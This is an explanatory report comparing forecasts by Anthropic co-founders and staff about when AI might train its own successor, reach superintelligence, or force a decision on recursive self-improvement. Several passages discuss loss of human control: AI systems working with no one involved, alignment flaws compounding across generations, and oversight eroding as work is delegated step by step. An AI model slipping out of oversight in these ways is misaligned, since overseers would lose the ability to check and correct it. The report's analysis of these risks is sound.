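# What Anthropic's Co-founders and Staff Forecast About Advanced AI, Apart from Its Chief Executive

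## Who is forecasting, and what they are forecasting

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in January 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October in order to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

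Anthropic's best-known forecaster is its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but several of his co-founders and employees have also put dates or odds on future AI developments. Some have predicted when superintelligence will arrive, some when AI will build its own successor, and one when people must decide whether to allow that. Most of the dates fall between 2027 and 2030, but they often refer to different events, so the dates alone don't show how far the forecasters agree or what an outsider can learn from any agreement.

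### The people

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientist, came to AI from physics. In July 2025 his colleague Benjamin Mann said on a podcast that Kaplan was technically still a professor at Johns Hopkins University, on leave (*Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, 2025, machine-made transcript).

Jack Clark, another co-founder, was a technology journalist until he joined OpenAI in 2016. He ran public policy at Anthropic for more than five years, according to The Verge, and older articles describe him in that role. In March 2026 he became Head of Public Benefit and took charge of the Anthropic Institute, a new research arm that studies how advanced AI affects jobs, security and society. He published his forecast in his newsletter, Import AI.

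Mann's status as a co-founder is unclear. He helped develop the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI, left with the founding group and has been at Anthropic from the start. A company spokesperson said in October 2026 that it was still fair to call him a co-founder. But Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the company, in a footnote to the share filing, describes him only as "often referred to as a co-founder". It leaves him out of the group of seven that will hold 50.1% of shareholder votes: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Clark, Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Mann co-leads Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm. He said in the 2025 interview that he no longer did AI research and worked on products, so his estimate comes from someone who is close to the researchers but does not currently do research himself.

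Below the founders, some researchers and economists also speak publicly under their own names. Many of them work in or near Clark's institute, which absorbed three teams: one that stress-tests new models, one that studies how people use AI, and one that tracks its effect on the economy. The economist Anton Korinek, on leave from the University of Virginia, joined to study how AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who had done related work at OpenAI, joined to connect the economic research to model training. Economists and machine learning researchers tend to care about different milestones, which is one reason they may mean different things by "transformative".

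### Five events under one date

The least demanding of the events is AI becoming able to do most white-collar work, even if employers take years to use that ability. Mann measures something close to this with what he calls the economic Turing test, which he says he did not invent. AI passes the test for a job if an employer takes it on for a month or three, decides to hire it, and only then finds out that it is a machine. Mann would say that transformative AI had arrived if AI could pass in half of all jobs, weighted by the money they account for. To pass, an AI system has to be worth hiring, but it doesn't have to be better than the best person in the profession.

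Anthropic's own term, "powerful AI", sets a higher standard. It means AI that outperforms top human experts in most fields and can work on its own for long periods. Amodei calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but could also be considerably further out. The other forecasts can be compared with this one.

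Automated AI research, a narrower concept, means AI systems doing all the research and engineering needed to build a better AI system, with no human involved. Clark (2026) describes it in *Import AI 455* as a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) autonomously training its own successor. This goes well beyond AI writing most of a laboratory's code while people choose the experiments. It may still fall short of powerful AI, because such a system need not be good at law or medicine. Clark argues that it might not need radical new ideas either, since the field advances mostly by methodical work in which people scale a system up, see what breaks and fix it.

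Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people expect automated AI research to lead there through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a more capable successor. People disagree about how many rounds this would take and how long each would last. Someone could accept Clark's forecast in full and still think superintelligence is decades away, if they expected the gains from each round to shrink quickly enough.

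The last event is the decision by humans to permit recursive self-improvement. Kaplan's forecast is for this decision, which he placed between 2027 and 2030 in an interview with The Guardian.

Even within Anthropic, the term "recursive self-improvement" has been used in two senses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its successor, and says "We are not there yet". In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* used the term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and said this was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements are compatible because only the first definition requires that people no longer be involved in the process.

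The word "singularity" causes similar confusion. Clark told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October 2026 that the singularity "has now begun", and he printed the speech in *Import AI 477* (2026). He meant that science and technology in general are accelerating, to the point where people struggle to keep up. Five months earlier he had given odds on a different event, so he was not saying that his forecast had come true early.

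### What "2028" refers to

The table sets the main statements side by side, in the order in which the speakers made them.

| Speaker | Date of statement | Event | Date or probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mann | July 2025 | "Some kind of" superintelligence | Even odds by about 2028 |
| Kaplan | December 2025 | Decision on whether to let AI systems train themselves | Between 2027 and 2030 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI | Perhaps one to two years away, perhaps considerably longer |
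| Clark | May 2026 | A frontier model trains its successor with no human involved | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |

Mann and Clark forecast different events, although they seem to agree almost exactly. When the podcast's host asked Mann how he would recognise superintelligence, he returned to the economic Turing test and offered an alternative sign, world economic output growing by more than 10% a year. These economic measures are looser than the strict meaning of superintelligence. Clark forecasts a single technical feat inside an AI laboratory. If a model had trained its successor unaided by the end of 2028, but AI systems still failed at two-thirds of the world's paid work because they handled long projects with other people badly, Clark's event would have happened and Mann's would not. Mann's could also happen without Clark's, if AI were good enough for two-thirds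 of that work while human researchers still supplied the ideas for each new model.

Journalists and publicists often lose these distinctions, usually by substituting a more familiar term. The producers' episode notes for Mann's interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, list among the topics his reasons why AGI is "likely coming by 2027-2028". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as a person in all areas. Mann had called AGI a loaded term that he now tends to avoid. He had given even odds, which is weaker than "likely", and his forecast was for something he called superintelligence.

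Coverage of Kaplan's interview created a similar problem. Landymore's *Risky Business*, a report for the website Futurism, gives the decision and its dates correctly, then moves straight to an "intelligence explosion" that could produce AGI. Kaplan's dates apply to the decision, but a hurried reader will attach them to the explosion.

### Reading a median, a probability and a window

A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. The other half of the probability covers the event happening later or never. Someone with a median of 2028 is therefore not confident that the event will happen that year, and would not be surprised if it still hadn't happened by 2030.

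Clark has not named a median, but his figures of 30% by the end of 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028 imply one. If the 30 percentage points between them accumulate evenly over 2028, the total reaches 50% around the end of August. The remaining 40% has no date. Clark writes that if the event has not come by the end of 2028, that will have revealed some fundamental deficiency in the present approach, and people will have to invent a way forward. That could take three years or thirty. Because of this open end, this report compares medians rather than averages. A few very late dates would push an average far into the future, and any real chance of "never" would leave it undefined, but neither would change the median.

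A probability by a date is also harder to check than a prediction. If Clark had simply predicted automated AI research by the end of 2028, its absence on January 1, 2029 would prove him wrong. But he gave it a 60% chance, which leaves a 40% chance that it won't happen by then. The usual check is to collect many such forecasts and see whether the things a person rates at 60% happen about six times in ten, but nobody can do that with an event that happens once. Outsiders can only judge the reasoning and the forecaster's record on smaller questions. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark restated his view as "more likely than not", which is easier to take in but would fit 51% as well as 90%.

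Kaplan expects that between 2027 and 2030 people will face a choice about whether to let AI train itself, and they could refuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that American law include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Congress passed such limits in 2028, Kaplan would have been right about the decision even though self-training AI had not arrived. There may also be no recognisable moment of choice. Anthropic already hands a growing share of AI development to its own models, and a company could go from delegating most of the work to delegating all of it without ever formally deciding to.

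The date of each statement also matters. A forecast of "one to two years" made in January 2026 means 2027 or the beginning of 2028. Mann gave his estimate in July 2025, before the strongest models in Clark's essay, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, came out, so readers can't assume he still holds it.

Even when two people forecast the same event for the same date, their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it independently, and there are reasons to doubt that these forecasters did. Mann said he mostly defers to outside forecasters on timing, and Clark says his view rests primarily on public information, so neither estimate is based purely on inside knowledge. Anthropic also has an official position. When it launched the institute in March 2026, it described accelerating progress as one of its core convictions and predicted "far more dramatic progress" within two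 years, so an employee who gives an early date is agreeing with the company's stated belief.

The speakers also influence the outcomes they forecast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded from the share filing that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. When Clark introduced the Bangkok speech, he described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people making it happen.

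## Jared Kaplan's interview: a decision about self-improving AI between 2027 and 2030

On December 1, 2025, The Guardian published *The Biggest Decision Yet*, an interview with Kaplan about whether people should let AI systems train themselves. He thought the choice could come between 2027 and 2030, and he wanted governments and the wider public to take part in it. He also expected AI to be able to do most white-collar work in two to three years, or between December 2027 and December 2028.

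### Kaplan's words and the newspaper's

The years 2027 and 2030 come from the newspaper's paraphrase of Kaplan, not from a quotation, and in the paraphrase the decision "could" come in that period. The article's headline claim, that humanity must decide by 2030, is firmer, but it is the reporter's. Landymore's retelling for Futurism kept the same years but stated them more firmly still, as something Kaplan "predicts".

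Saying that the decision could come between 2027 and 2030 allows for it to come later or not at all, while saying that humanity must take it by 2030 sets a deadline. Kaplan attached no probability to the range, so nobody can work out a median from it. The midpoint, the turn of 2028 to 2029, would be his median only if he thought early and late dates equally likely and ruled out everything outside the range.

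The newspaper quoted Kaplan directly on how much the decision matters. He called it the "ultimate risk" and "an extremely high-stakes decision", and said Anthropic viewed it as maybe the "biggest decision or scariest thing to do". The phrase "most white-collar work" is also a direct quotation, but the newspaper again paraphrased his timeframe, in this case two to three years. The interview is therefore better evidence of how seriously he takes the decision than of when he expects it.

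### How he reaches the decision

The argument starts from three exponential trends: investment in AI, AI companies' revenue, and the length of the tasks AI systems can finish. Investment pays for the computing power that trains bigger models, and revenue gives investors a reason to keep investing. Task length comes closest to measuring ability directly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures it as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a system completes 50% of the time.

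If time horizons doubled every seven months from the date of the interview, they would be between three and four times as long by January 2027 and about 420 times as long by the end of 2030. In June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at four months. At that rate, the 420-fold increase would take just under three years and arrive in late 2028. However, nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI system needs before it can run AI research alone. The trend supports the idea that the decision is approaching, but we can't use it to determine which year in Kaplan's range is most likely.

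If the trends continue, developers will at some point have an AI about as capable as they are. It could help them build a smarter one, which would begin recursive self-improvement. "It sounds like a kind of scary process," Kaplan said. "You don't know where you end up." Companies already use large models to train small ones, a technique called distillation, but Landymore points out that this essentially lets the small model catch up with the large one. Kaplan is worried about models that produce something better than themselves without human involvement.

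Kaplan is optimistic about making AI systems act in line with human interests (alignment) up to about human level, but he has doubts beyond that. It makes some sense for his confidence to drop there, because people can usually check the work of a system that is no more capable than they are. If a system is more capable than its checkers and designs its successor, a flaw in its aims could pass to the next model before anyone notices.

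Kaplan named two risks. The first is losing control of AI systems, because "once no one's involved in the process, you don't really know" what they are doing. He wanted to know whether they would be helpful and harmless, understand people, and let people keep control over their own lives. The second is misuse, where a person or group uses a very capable system to do harm. Solving the first problem wouldn't necessarily solve the second, because an AI that obeyed its operator perfectly would also obey an operator with bad intentions.

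Kaplan acknowledged that people like him could be wrong and that progress could level off. "Maybe the best AI ever is the AI that we have right now," he said, but added that Anthropic didn't believe it. Landymore argued that warnings of doom are a kind of advertising, since they imply that the technology is enormously powerful. That is a fair reason to be careful about Kaplan's motives, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Landymore also noted that Yann LeCun, one of the field's founding figures, doubts that large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, can develop into the systems Kaplan fears. If LeCun is right, these models won't become as capable as their makers, and the decision won't arise unless researchers find another approach.

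A year later, progress has not reached the plateau that Kaplan thought possible. One sign is pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text after the first and largest stage of its training (lower is better). In November 2026 OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, tested on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The figures cover only one company's models and one kind of text, and a lower loss doesn't translate directly into an ability to do research.

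### A decision window and an arrival forecast

An AI can train its own successor only if this becomes possible and the people in charge allow it, so a forecast that it will happen by some date combines two probabilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it becomes possible by the end of 2028, and a 75% chance that the people who could do it then go ahead. Multiplying the two gives 60%, about the probability Clark puts on the event by that date. Two people could agree on this forecast while disagreeing about both parts, since someone who was 95% sure of the technology but gave only a 63% chance of permission would reach almost the same number.

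Kaplan's range of 2027 to 2030 is for when people will have to decide whether to let AI train itself, so it is mostly a forecast about capability. People can't face a real choice about this unless AI can train itself or is close to being able to. His range therefore implies that AI could be at or near that level by 2030, but it doesn't indicate how likely people are to go ahead. If they refused, his forecast could still be right, while a forecast that self-training AI would arrive by then would be wrong.

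Clark expects that within a year or two a model below the frontier will train its successor from start to finish, as a proof of concept. That demonstration could force companies and governments to decide about self-improving AI before any frontier model can train its own successor.

Kaplan's own forecast could also fail if AI stalls well short of the required ability or the decision comes after 2030. It is harder to say what would count as success, because he didn't specify who has to decide or what they have to do. A law or a board vote at one company would probably qualify.

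His forecast about white-collar work has no such choice built into it, because it concerns only what AI will be able to do.

### Whether Kaplan has moved

Kaplan had considered similar dates before the interview. In June 2024 he gave an online talk, *Human Level AI by 2030?*, to an audience at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He set out to explain why AI could plausibly be better than humans at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade (Kaplan, 2024).

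In January 2026, less than two months after the Guardian interview, Kaplan gave about a 50% chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists in two or three years (Wolchover, 2026, *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, Quanta Magazine). By then, AI systems would be writing papers "pretty autonomously" that were as good as those of Edward Witten or Nima Arkani-Hamed, two of the field's most admired theorists. That puts his median between early 2028 and early 2029.

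This looks like a shift of a year or two towards earlier dates, and the statement is certainly more definite. But "plausible" could describe a 20% chance or a 60% chance, and AI could outperform physicists without replacing them, so the two statements don't show exactly how much his forecast changed. He also told Wolchover that he doesn't think much about plans beyond a couple of years, which is slightly at odds with a decision window whose end was then almost five years away.

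Kaplan's forecast was about a field he knows. He did his doctorate under Arkani-Hamed and worked in physics until 2019, when he left because he thought AI might progress faster than almost any science in history. Not all physicists have accepted his forecast. Cari Cesarotti, a theorist at CERN, told Wolchover that she notices chatbots' mistakes and thinks AI is making people worse at physics.

4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), a post on a physics blog, argues instead that AI would be slow to replace theorists even if it could write papers as good as Witten's within three years. Witten is retired, so he has no job to lose. Universities hire people who can win grants, and AI systems can't apply for them. Some subfields would ban AI-written papers while others accepted them, so the change would spread unevenly over many years. The author suspects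 that studying under someone as brilliant as Arkani-Hamed misled Kaplan into thinking universities simply do whatever produces the best research.

The objection counts against the word "replaced" but not against the forecast about the quality of the papers. It also applies less well to AI companies than to physics departments. A university has little to gain by replacing its theorists with software, while a company racing its rivals to build the next model has a strong reason to automate its research as soon as it can. The delay between AI being able to do the research and being used for it is therefore likely to be much shorter at AI companies.

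Kaplan doesn't appear to have given new dates for the decision about self-training AI, but he has said more about how he thinks people should decide. In December 2025 he described a choice that could turn out well or terribly. A year later, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that, because of uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

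The last three words of that sentence are open to interpretation. In the interview, Kaplan worried about a process with no one involved, but oversight requires less than involvement. A person who reads a summary of what the AI systems did overnight and can switch them off is overseeing them in some sense, even if the systems chose every experiment themselves.

### Who would decide

Kaplan wanted society as a whole to take part in the decision, but only a few companies have the models. The Anthropic Institute's research agenda, which Axios described in May 2026, asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion that would test the decisions of "lab leadership, boards, and governments". Those are realistically the people who would decide, and the public could influence them only through its governments. The agenda also mentions the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow,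 and suggests that rival countries may need something similar for a crisis involving AI.

If five companies could each let an AI train its successor, any one of them could start the process, but preventing it would require all five to hold back. Kaplan's statements about Anthropic illustrate the difficulty of holding back alone. He once told TIME that the company's voluntary safety policy encouraged competitors to copy it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise, never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. According to Fortune (2026), Kaplan explained that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors carried on.

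If that reasoning holds for training in general, it also holds for letting AI do the training. A company that thinks stopping alone is pointless will probably allow it once it believes a rival is about to. It can keep refusing only if there is an agreement or a law, and Anthropic has since moved in that direction. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in June that the company wanted AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. In November Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong, though on Kaplan's reasoning from February, one company's willingness would not be enough.

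### A choice made in small steps

All of this assumes a recognisable moment of choice, but by late 2026 that moment was already hard to pinpoint. According to Anthropic, its staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 AI agents wrote and edited entire files. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had already told TIME that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" was a "present phenomenon", as Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports. OpenAI also said that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to build itself, and Google DeepMind said that one of its models had made its own training more efficient.

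People still direct the research, so none of this is the event Kaplan described. But the move from snippets to whole files happened without a collective decision, and the next steps may look just as ordinary. A company might let its models propose experiments, then choose among them, then interpret the results. Each change would save time and seem like a small step from the one before. By the end, people might be approving work they could no longer judge.

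One reason to think a distinct choice will remain is that training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and computing power, and somebody has to approve their use. Even if AI systems had designed every part of the next model, a person could still refuse to start the run. Whether that is a real decision depends on whether the person understands the plan well enough to have grounds for refusing, and on how much the company would lose by waiting.

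Companies could also create such moments deliberately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that they adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its AI systems. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model could therefore become much better at AI research without any change in its pretraining loss, and a limit based on loss alone would not make a company stop and decide whether to continue.

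## Jack Clark's written forecast: 60% by the end of 2028

Jack Clark published the most fully argued forecast by an Anthropic co-founder on May 4, 2026, in issue 455 of his newsletter. He put probabilities on a technical event and laid out his evidence, whereas Kaplan had described a coming decision without giving odds.

Clark puts the chance of a frontier model autonomously training its own successor at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% for 2027, and he doesn't expect it in 2026. His wording leaves unclear whether a model must actually do this or only be able to. He starts the essay by writing that AI research with no human involved "happens" by the end of 2028, but he explains this as a system that "could plausibly" build its successor, and by the end of the essay the model only has to be "able to" train one. If a company had such a model in 2028 but chose not to use it that way, the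 forecast would be correct only if the ability is enough.

He calls his view reluctant because the implications are so large. One of his worries, which resembles Kaplan's, is that a flaw could pass from each model to the next. If an alignment technique is 99.9% accurate and each generation builds the next, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. This assumes that nobody repairs the errors along the way.

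### The benchmarks he had in May

Clark bases his case on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. He accepts that each has flaws and relies on the trend across all of them. Most of his examples cover work that AI researchers and engineers do every day.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Early result | Result by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix faults that users reported in real software | About 2% (Claude 2, late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
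| METR time horizon | Complete tasks half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person | About 30 seconds (GPT-3.5, 2022) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reproduce a research paper's results from its code | About 21.5% (GPT-4o, September 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 machine learning contests | 16.9% (o1, October 2024) | 64.4% (Gemini 3, February 2026) |
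| PostTrainBench | Improve small language models by training them further | None given | 25–28%, against 51% for versions trained by people |
| Anthropic's training-speed task | Speed up the code that trains a small language model | 2.9 times faster (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 52 times faster (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |

A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code in Anthropic's task run four times faster, so a 52-fold speedup is striking. But it doesn't mean that AI could speed up the training of a frontier model nearly as much. The task uses a small model on ordinary processors and starts from unoptimised code, whereas experts at frontier companies have already spent years improving theirs.

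Of these series, the time horizon bears most directly on a date. It grew from 30 seconds to 12 hours in roughly four years, a 1,440-fold increase. That is about ten and a half doublings, or one every four to five months. Reaching a year of one person's work, about 2,000 hours, would take another seven to eight doublings. At the same pace, that would happen between the middle of 2028 and early 2029. Clark doesn't make this calculation, but it shows why someone who trusts the trend might settle on a date close to his. The calculation is clearly weak in two ways, because a system that fails half the time needs someone to catch the failures, and a frontier model takes many people's work.

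Newer models have since made this evidence out of date. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes a materials science test in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 designed their own experiments and coped with a simulator that left out real physics.

### From engineering to research

The benchmarks mostly show that AI can do engineering. Clark connects this to automated research by arguing that AI research is largely engineering. Researchers scale systems up, fix what breaks, and spend much of their time rerunning experiments with different settings. Software can choose those settings, as an early technique called neural architecture search did for the design of neural networks. AI agents can also supervise other agents, so a group can divide up a project too large for one. He concludes that even fairly uncreative systems could advance the field, though more slowly than systems with original ideas.

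Clark also expects at least some progress because companies are spending so much money on automating AI research. OpenAI had set itself the goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to automate AI research.

In May, Clark gave only 30% for 2027 because he thought AI still lacked creativity. His best evidence of AI creativity came from mathematics, but it was thin. Mathematicians had used a Gemini model on about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, only one of which they thought interesting. Clark also mentioned Move 37, which surprised expert players when DeepMind's AlphaGo made it in a 2016 match of the board game Go. Ten years later, he couldn't name a more impressive example of machine insight, and he counted that as weak evidence against his own forecast.

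One objection is that benchmarks are easier than research. In SWE-Bench, someone has already found the fault and written the tests that show whether a repair works. A researcher has to decide which question is worth the computing power, and may wait weeks to find out whether it was. Clark concedes part of this, noting that AI is unusually well suited to writing kernels, the low-level code that runs calculations on AI chips, because a computer can easily check the result. He also describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents beat a human-designed baseline on an AI safety problem. However, a person had chosen the direction of the research, the scale was small, and the result didn't carry over to a production model.

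PostTrainBench comes closest to the event Clark is forecasting, because it has one AI system train another. The best models achieved about half the improvement that human experts did.

Clark replies that results on all of these benchmarks once looked unimpressive, and that AI systems improved dramatically on them within a year at most. The same pattern has since appeared on ProgramBench, a newer test in which an AI must rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. When it came out in May 2026, no model could fully rebuild any of the 200 programs. By the autumn, Clark reports, Claude Opus 5.5 had fully rebuilt 18.5% of them. The share that passed more than 95% of their tests rose from 3% to 70.5%. This is a good reason to expect AI to master whatever people can turn into a benchmark, but weaker evidence that it will master the parts of research nobody has managed to benchmark.

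Those parts matter more to this forecast than to most claims about AI, because the event is all or nothing. When discussing the economy, Clark cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps you can't speed up limit the speed of the whole. The same rule applies to research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual pace, research would go ten times as fast. That would transform the industry, but people would still be involved, so Clark's event would not have happened. Someone could accept every number in his table and still put the chance well below 60%.

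### What 30% and 60% imply

Clark doesn't expect the event in 2026, so his 30% for 2027 is in effect the chance that it happens by the end of that year. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gave the odds as 30 percent "by 2027", which readers could take to mean before 2027 begins.

The total rises by another 30 percentage points in 2028. There is a 70% chance that the event won't have happened before then, so the chance that it happens in 2028, if it hasn't already, is 0.30 divided by 0.70, or about 43%. That is up from about 30% in 2027. The increase fits his argument, because if creativity is the missing part and models are gradually acquiring it, each year without success should leave them closer.

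If the chance stayed at 43% a year after 2028, the total would reach 77% by the end of 2029 and 87% by the end of 2030. But Clark remarked that failure by the end of 2028 would reveal a basic deficiency in current methods. If so, the yearly chance should drop sharply then. If it dropped to 10%, the total would be only 68% by the end of 2030 and wouldn't pass 75% until 2033.

Taken literally, the remark implies that if current methods are adequate, he thinks they will almost certainly succeed by the end of 2028, because failure by then would prove them deficient. His 40% is then the chance that they aren't adequate. On a softer reading, he might think there is a 70% chance that current methods are adequate, and an 86% chance that adequate methods succeed by the end of 2028. Multiplying the two gives 60%. If 2028 then ended without the event, his confidence in current methods should fall from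 70% to about 25%.

This makes the forecast more testable than most. A single outcome can't show whether 60% was the right number, but it can help us choose between Clark's forecast and a different one. If a sceptic gives the event a 10% chance by the end of 2028 and it happens, Clark will have given it six times the probability the sceptic did. If it doesn't happen, the sceptic will have given that outcome 90% and Clark 40%, which favours the sceptic by a little over two to one. Forecasters whose dates pass can usually add another year, but Clark has committed himself in advance to concluding that something is wrong with the approach if the event doesn't happen by then.

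Clark's forecast can be tested sooner, because he also expects a proof of concept from a smaller model by May 2028 at the latest. Mirendil, a start-up that works on automating AI research, has already come fairly close. It announced in the autumn that a single researcher working with AI had trained a competent coding model from scratch in three and a half months, for less than $10 million in computing costs. Clark thinks that a year earlier this would have taken a team of ten or more people. A person was still in charge, and Mirendil doesn't think it has reached fully autonomous self-improvement.

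Outsiders will find it hard to confirm the last step, from one person to none. Only the company would know whether people had quietly corrected the system, and the company might have a commercial reason to exaggerate the achievement or a political reason to hide it.

### The Oxford lecture

On May 20, sixteen days after the essay, Clark spoke at the University of Oxford. HAI Lab's *Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not* (2026) reports an audience of more than 400. Clark compared the technology he had in mind to a 3D printer that could print a finer print head for itself. He then made a series of dated predictions, which he published with the rest of the talk in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026).

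Clark forecast that by November 2026, AI would be good enough at biology to matter a great deal to both science and the risk of biological weapons. In April 2027, people and an AI system would together make a discovery that would later win a Nobel Prize. By November 2027, companies run entirely by AI would be earning tens of millions of dollars. Two-legged robots would start doing useful work alongside tradespeople in April 2028, and in December 2028 AI systems would be able to design their successors autonomously.

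The December 2028 date is the end of the period to which Clark had just given 60%, not a new forecast. Without the percentage, though, it sounds like a plain prediction, and listeners couldn't tell that he saw a 40% chance of it not coming true. Elsewhere in the lecture he said that such a system could arrive within two years, possibly sooner. Spreading the essay's probabilities evenly over 2028 gives about a 42% chance by May of that year, so "could" was a fair word. An attendee's blog post, *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford*, recorded the timescale as two to three years and added that Clark had called the December date conservative by some people's standards.

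The same post changed Clark's Nobel prediction more. According to the post, he predicted that a joint team would win the prize in April 2027, but he had predicted only the discovery. The prize often comes decades after the work, so nobody will be able to judge his prediction that April. The revenue of AI-run companies is much easier to check.

The biology prediction can already be checked. In his October lecture to the International Monetary Fund, Clark could point to viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, and to drugs in clinical trials that AI had largely designed. These fit his prediction, but he had said only that AI would be "highly relevant" to biology, which was unlikely to turn out false.

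Clark also told the Oxford audience that slowing AI down would probably be good if countries and companies could manage it gracefully, but that their rivalry prevented it. The attendee wasn't convinced. A handful of chip factories and data centres account for most of the computing power that AI needs, and people already measure it, so governments could limit it more easily than greenhouse gas emissions, which come from everywhere. Anyone who thinks such a limit is likely should put the chance of the event below Clark's 60%.

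Another response, Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27*, said the past five years fitted Clark's view of AI better than the alternatives, but called the uncertainty "uncomfortably large". It favoured working harder on alignment and preparing for upheaval, while also laying the groundwork to stop AI development if necessary, which is a more cautious conclusion than Clark drew in May.

In June, Clark was still giving the same year. Wisdom of Crowds introduced its New York conversation with him by saying that recursive self-improvement might arrive this decade and that he would name 2028 if pressed.

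### October: from 2028 to 2027

On October 12, Clark wrote in *Import AI 476* (2026) that full recursive self-improvement was now more likely to become possible in 2027, whereas he had previously thought 2028 more likely.

He gave no new percentages, and "more likely" could mean two things. He may mean that 2027 is now the most likely single year. For example, he might give 40% to 2027 and 25% to 2028, which would put his median around the end of May 2028. Or he may mean that the event will probably be possible by the end of 2027, so his old 30% has risen above 50%. On either reading, his median is probably earlier than the August 2028 implied by his May figures, but the second would be a much bigger change. His description of his old view doesn't show which he meant, because in May he had given the two years 30 percentage points each.

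The new evidence concerned creativity, the part he had said was missing. He pointed to that year's breakthroughs in mathematics and to a new benchmark of "research taste", the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested experiment design and interpretation on eight tasks typical of frontier AI development. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill don't affect the result. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

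Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. He expressed the results as a compute multiplier, where a model that matches the expert's score with half the experimental computing gets a two. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 2.3, so it needed about 43% as much computing as the expert. The estimate is uncertain because there were only eight tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, or from 87% of the expert's computing down to 23%.

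Clark pointed out that the multiplier of frontier models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that. His summary left out Sherburn's other measure, the models' final scores, which show no acceleration and a steady doubling time of 14.6 months. Both results can be true because, when extra experiments add little to a score, a slightly better score is equivalent to a lot of extra computing. The multiplier is arguably more useful for predicting AI progress, since computing power for experiments is expensive and scarce.

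TasteVal also gives the model its problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can choose a good one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer in *TASTE*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. Human researchers agree with the answer key an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, a little over a third of the way from the 50% expected by guessing to the human rate. The answer key records researchers' preferences rather than how well the proposals turned out, so a model that disagreed with them may sometimes have been right. Even so, the result suggests that in August 2026 models were much weaker at choosing research problems than at working on them.

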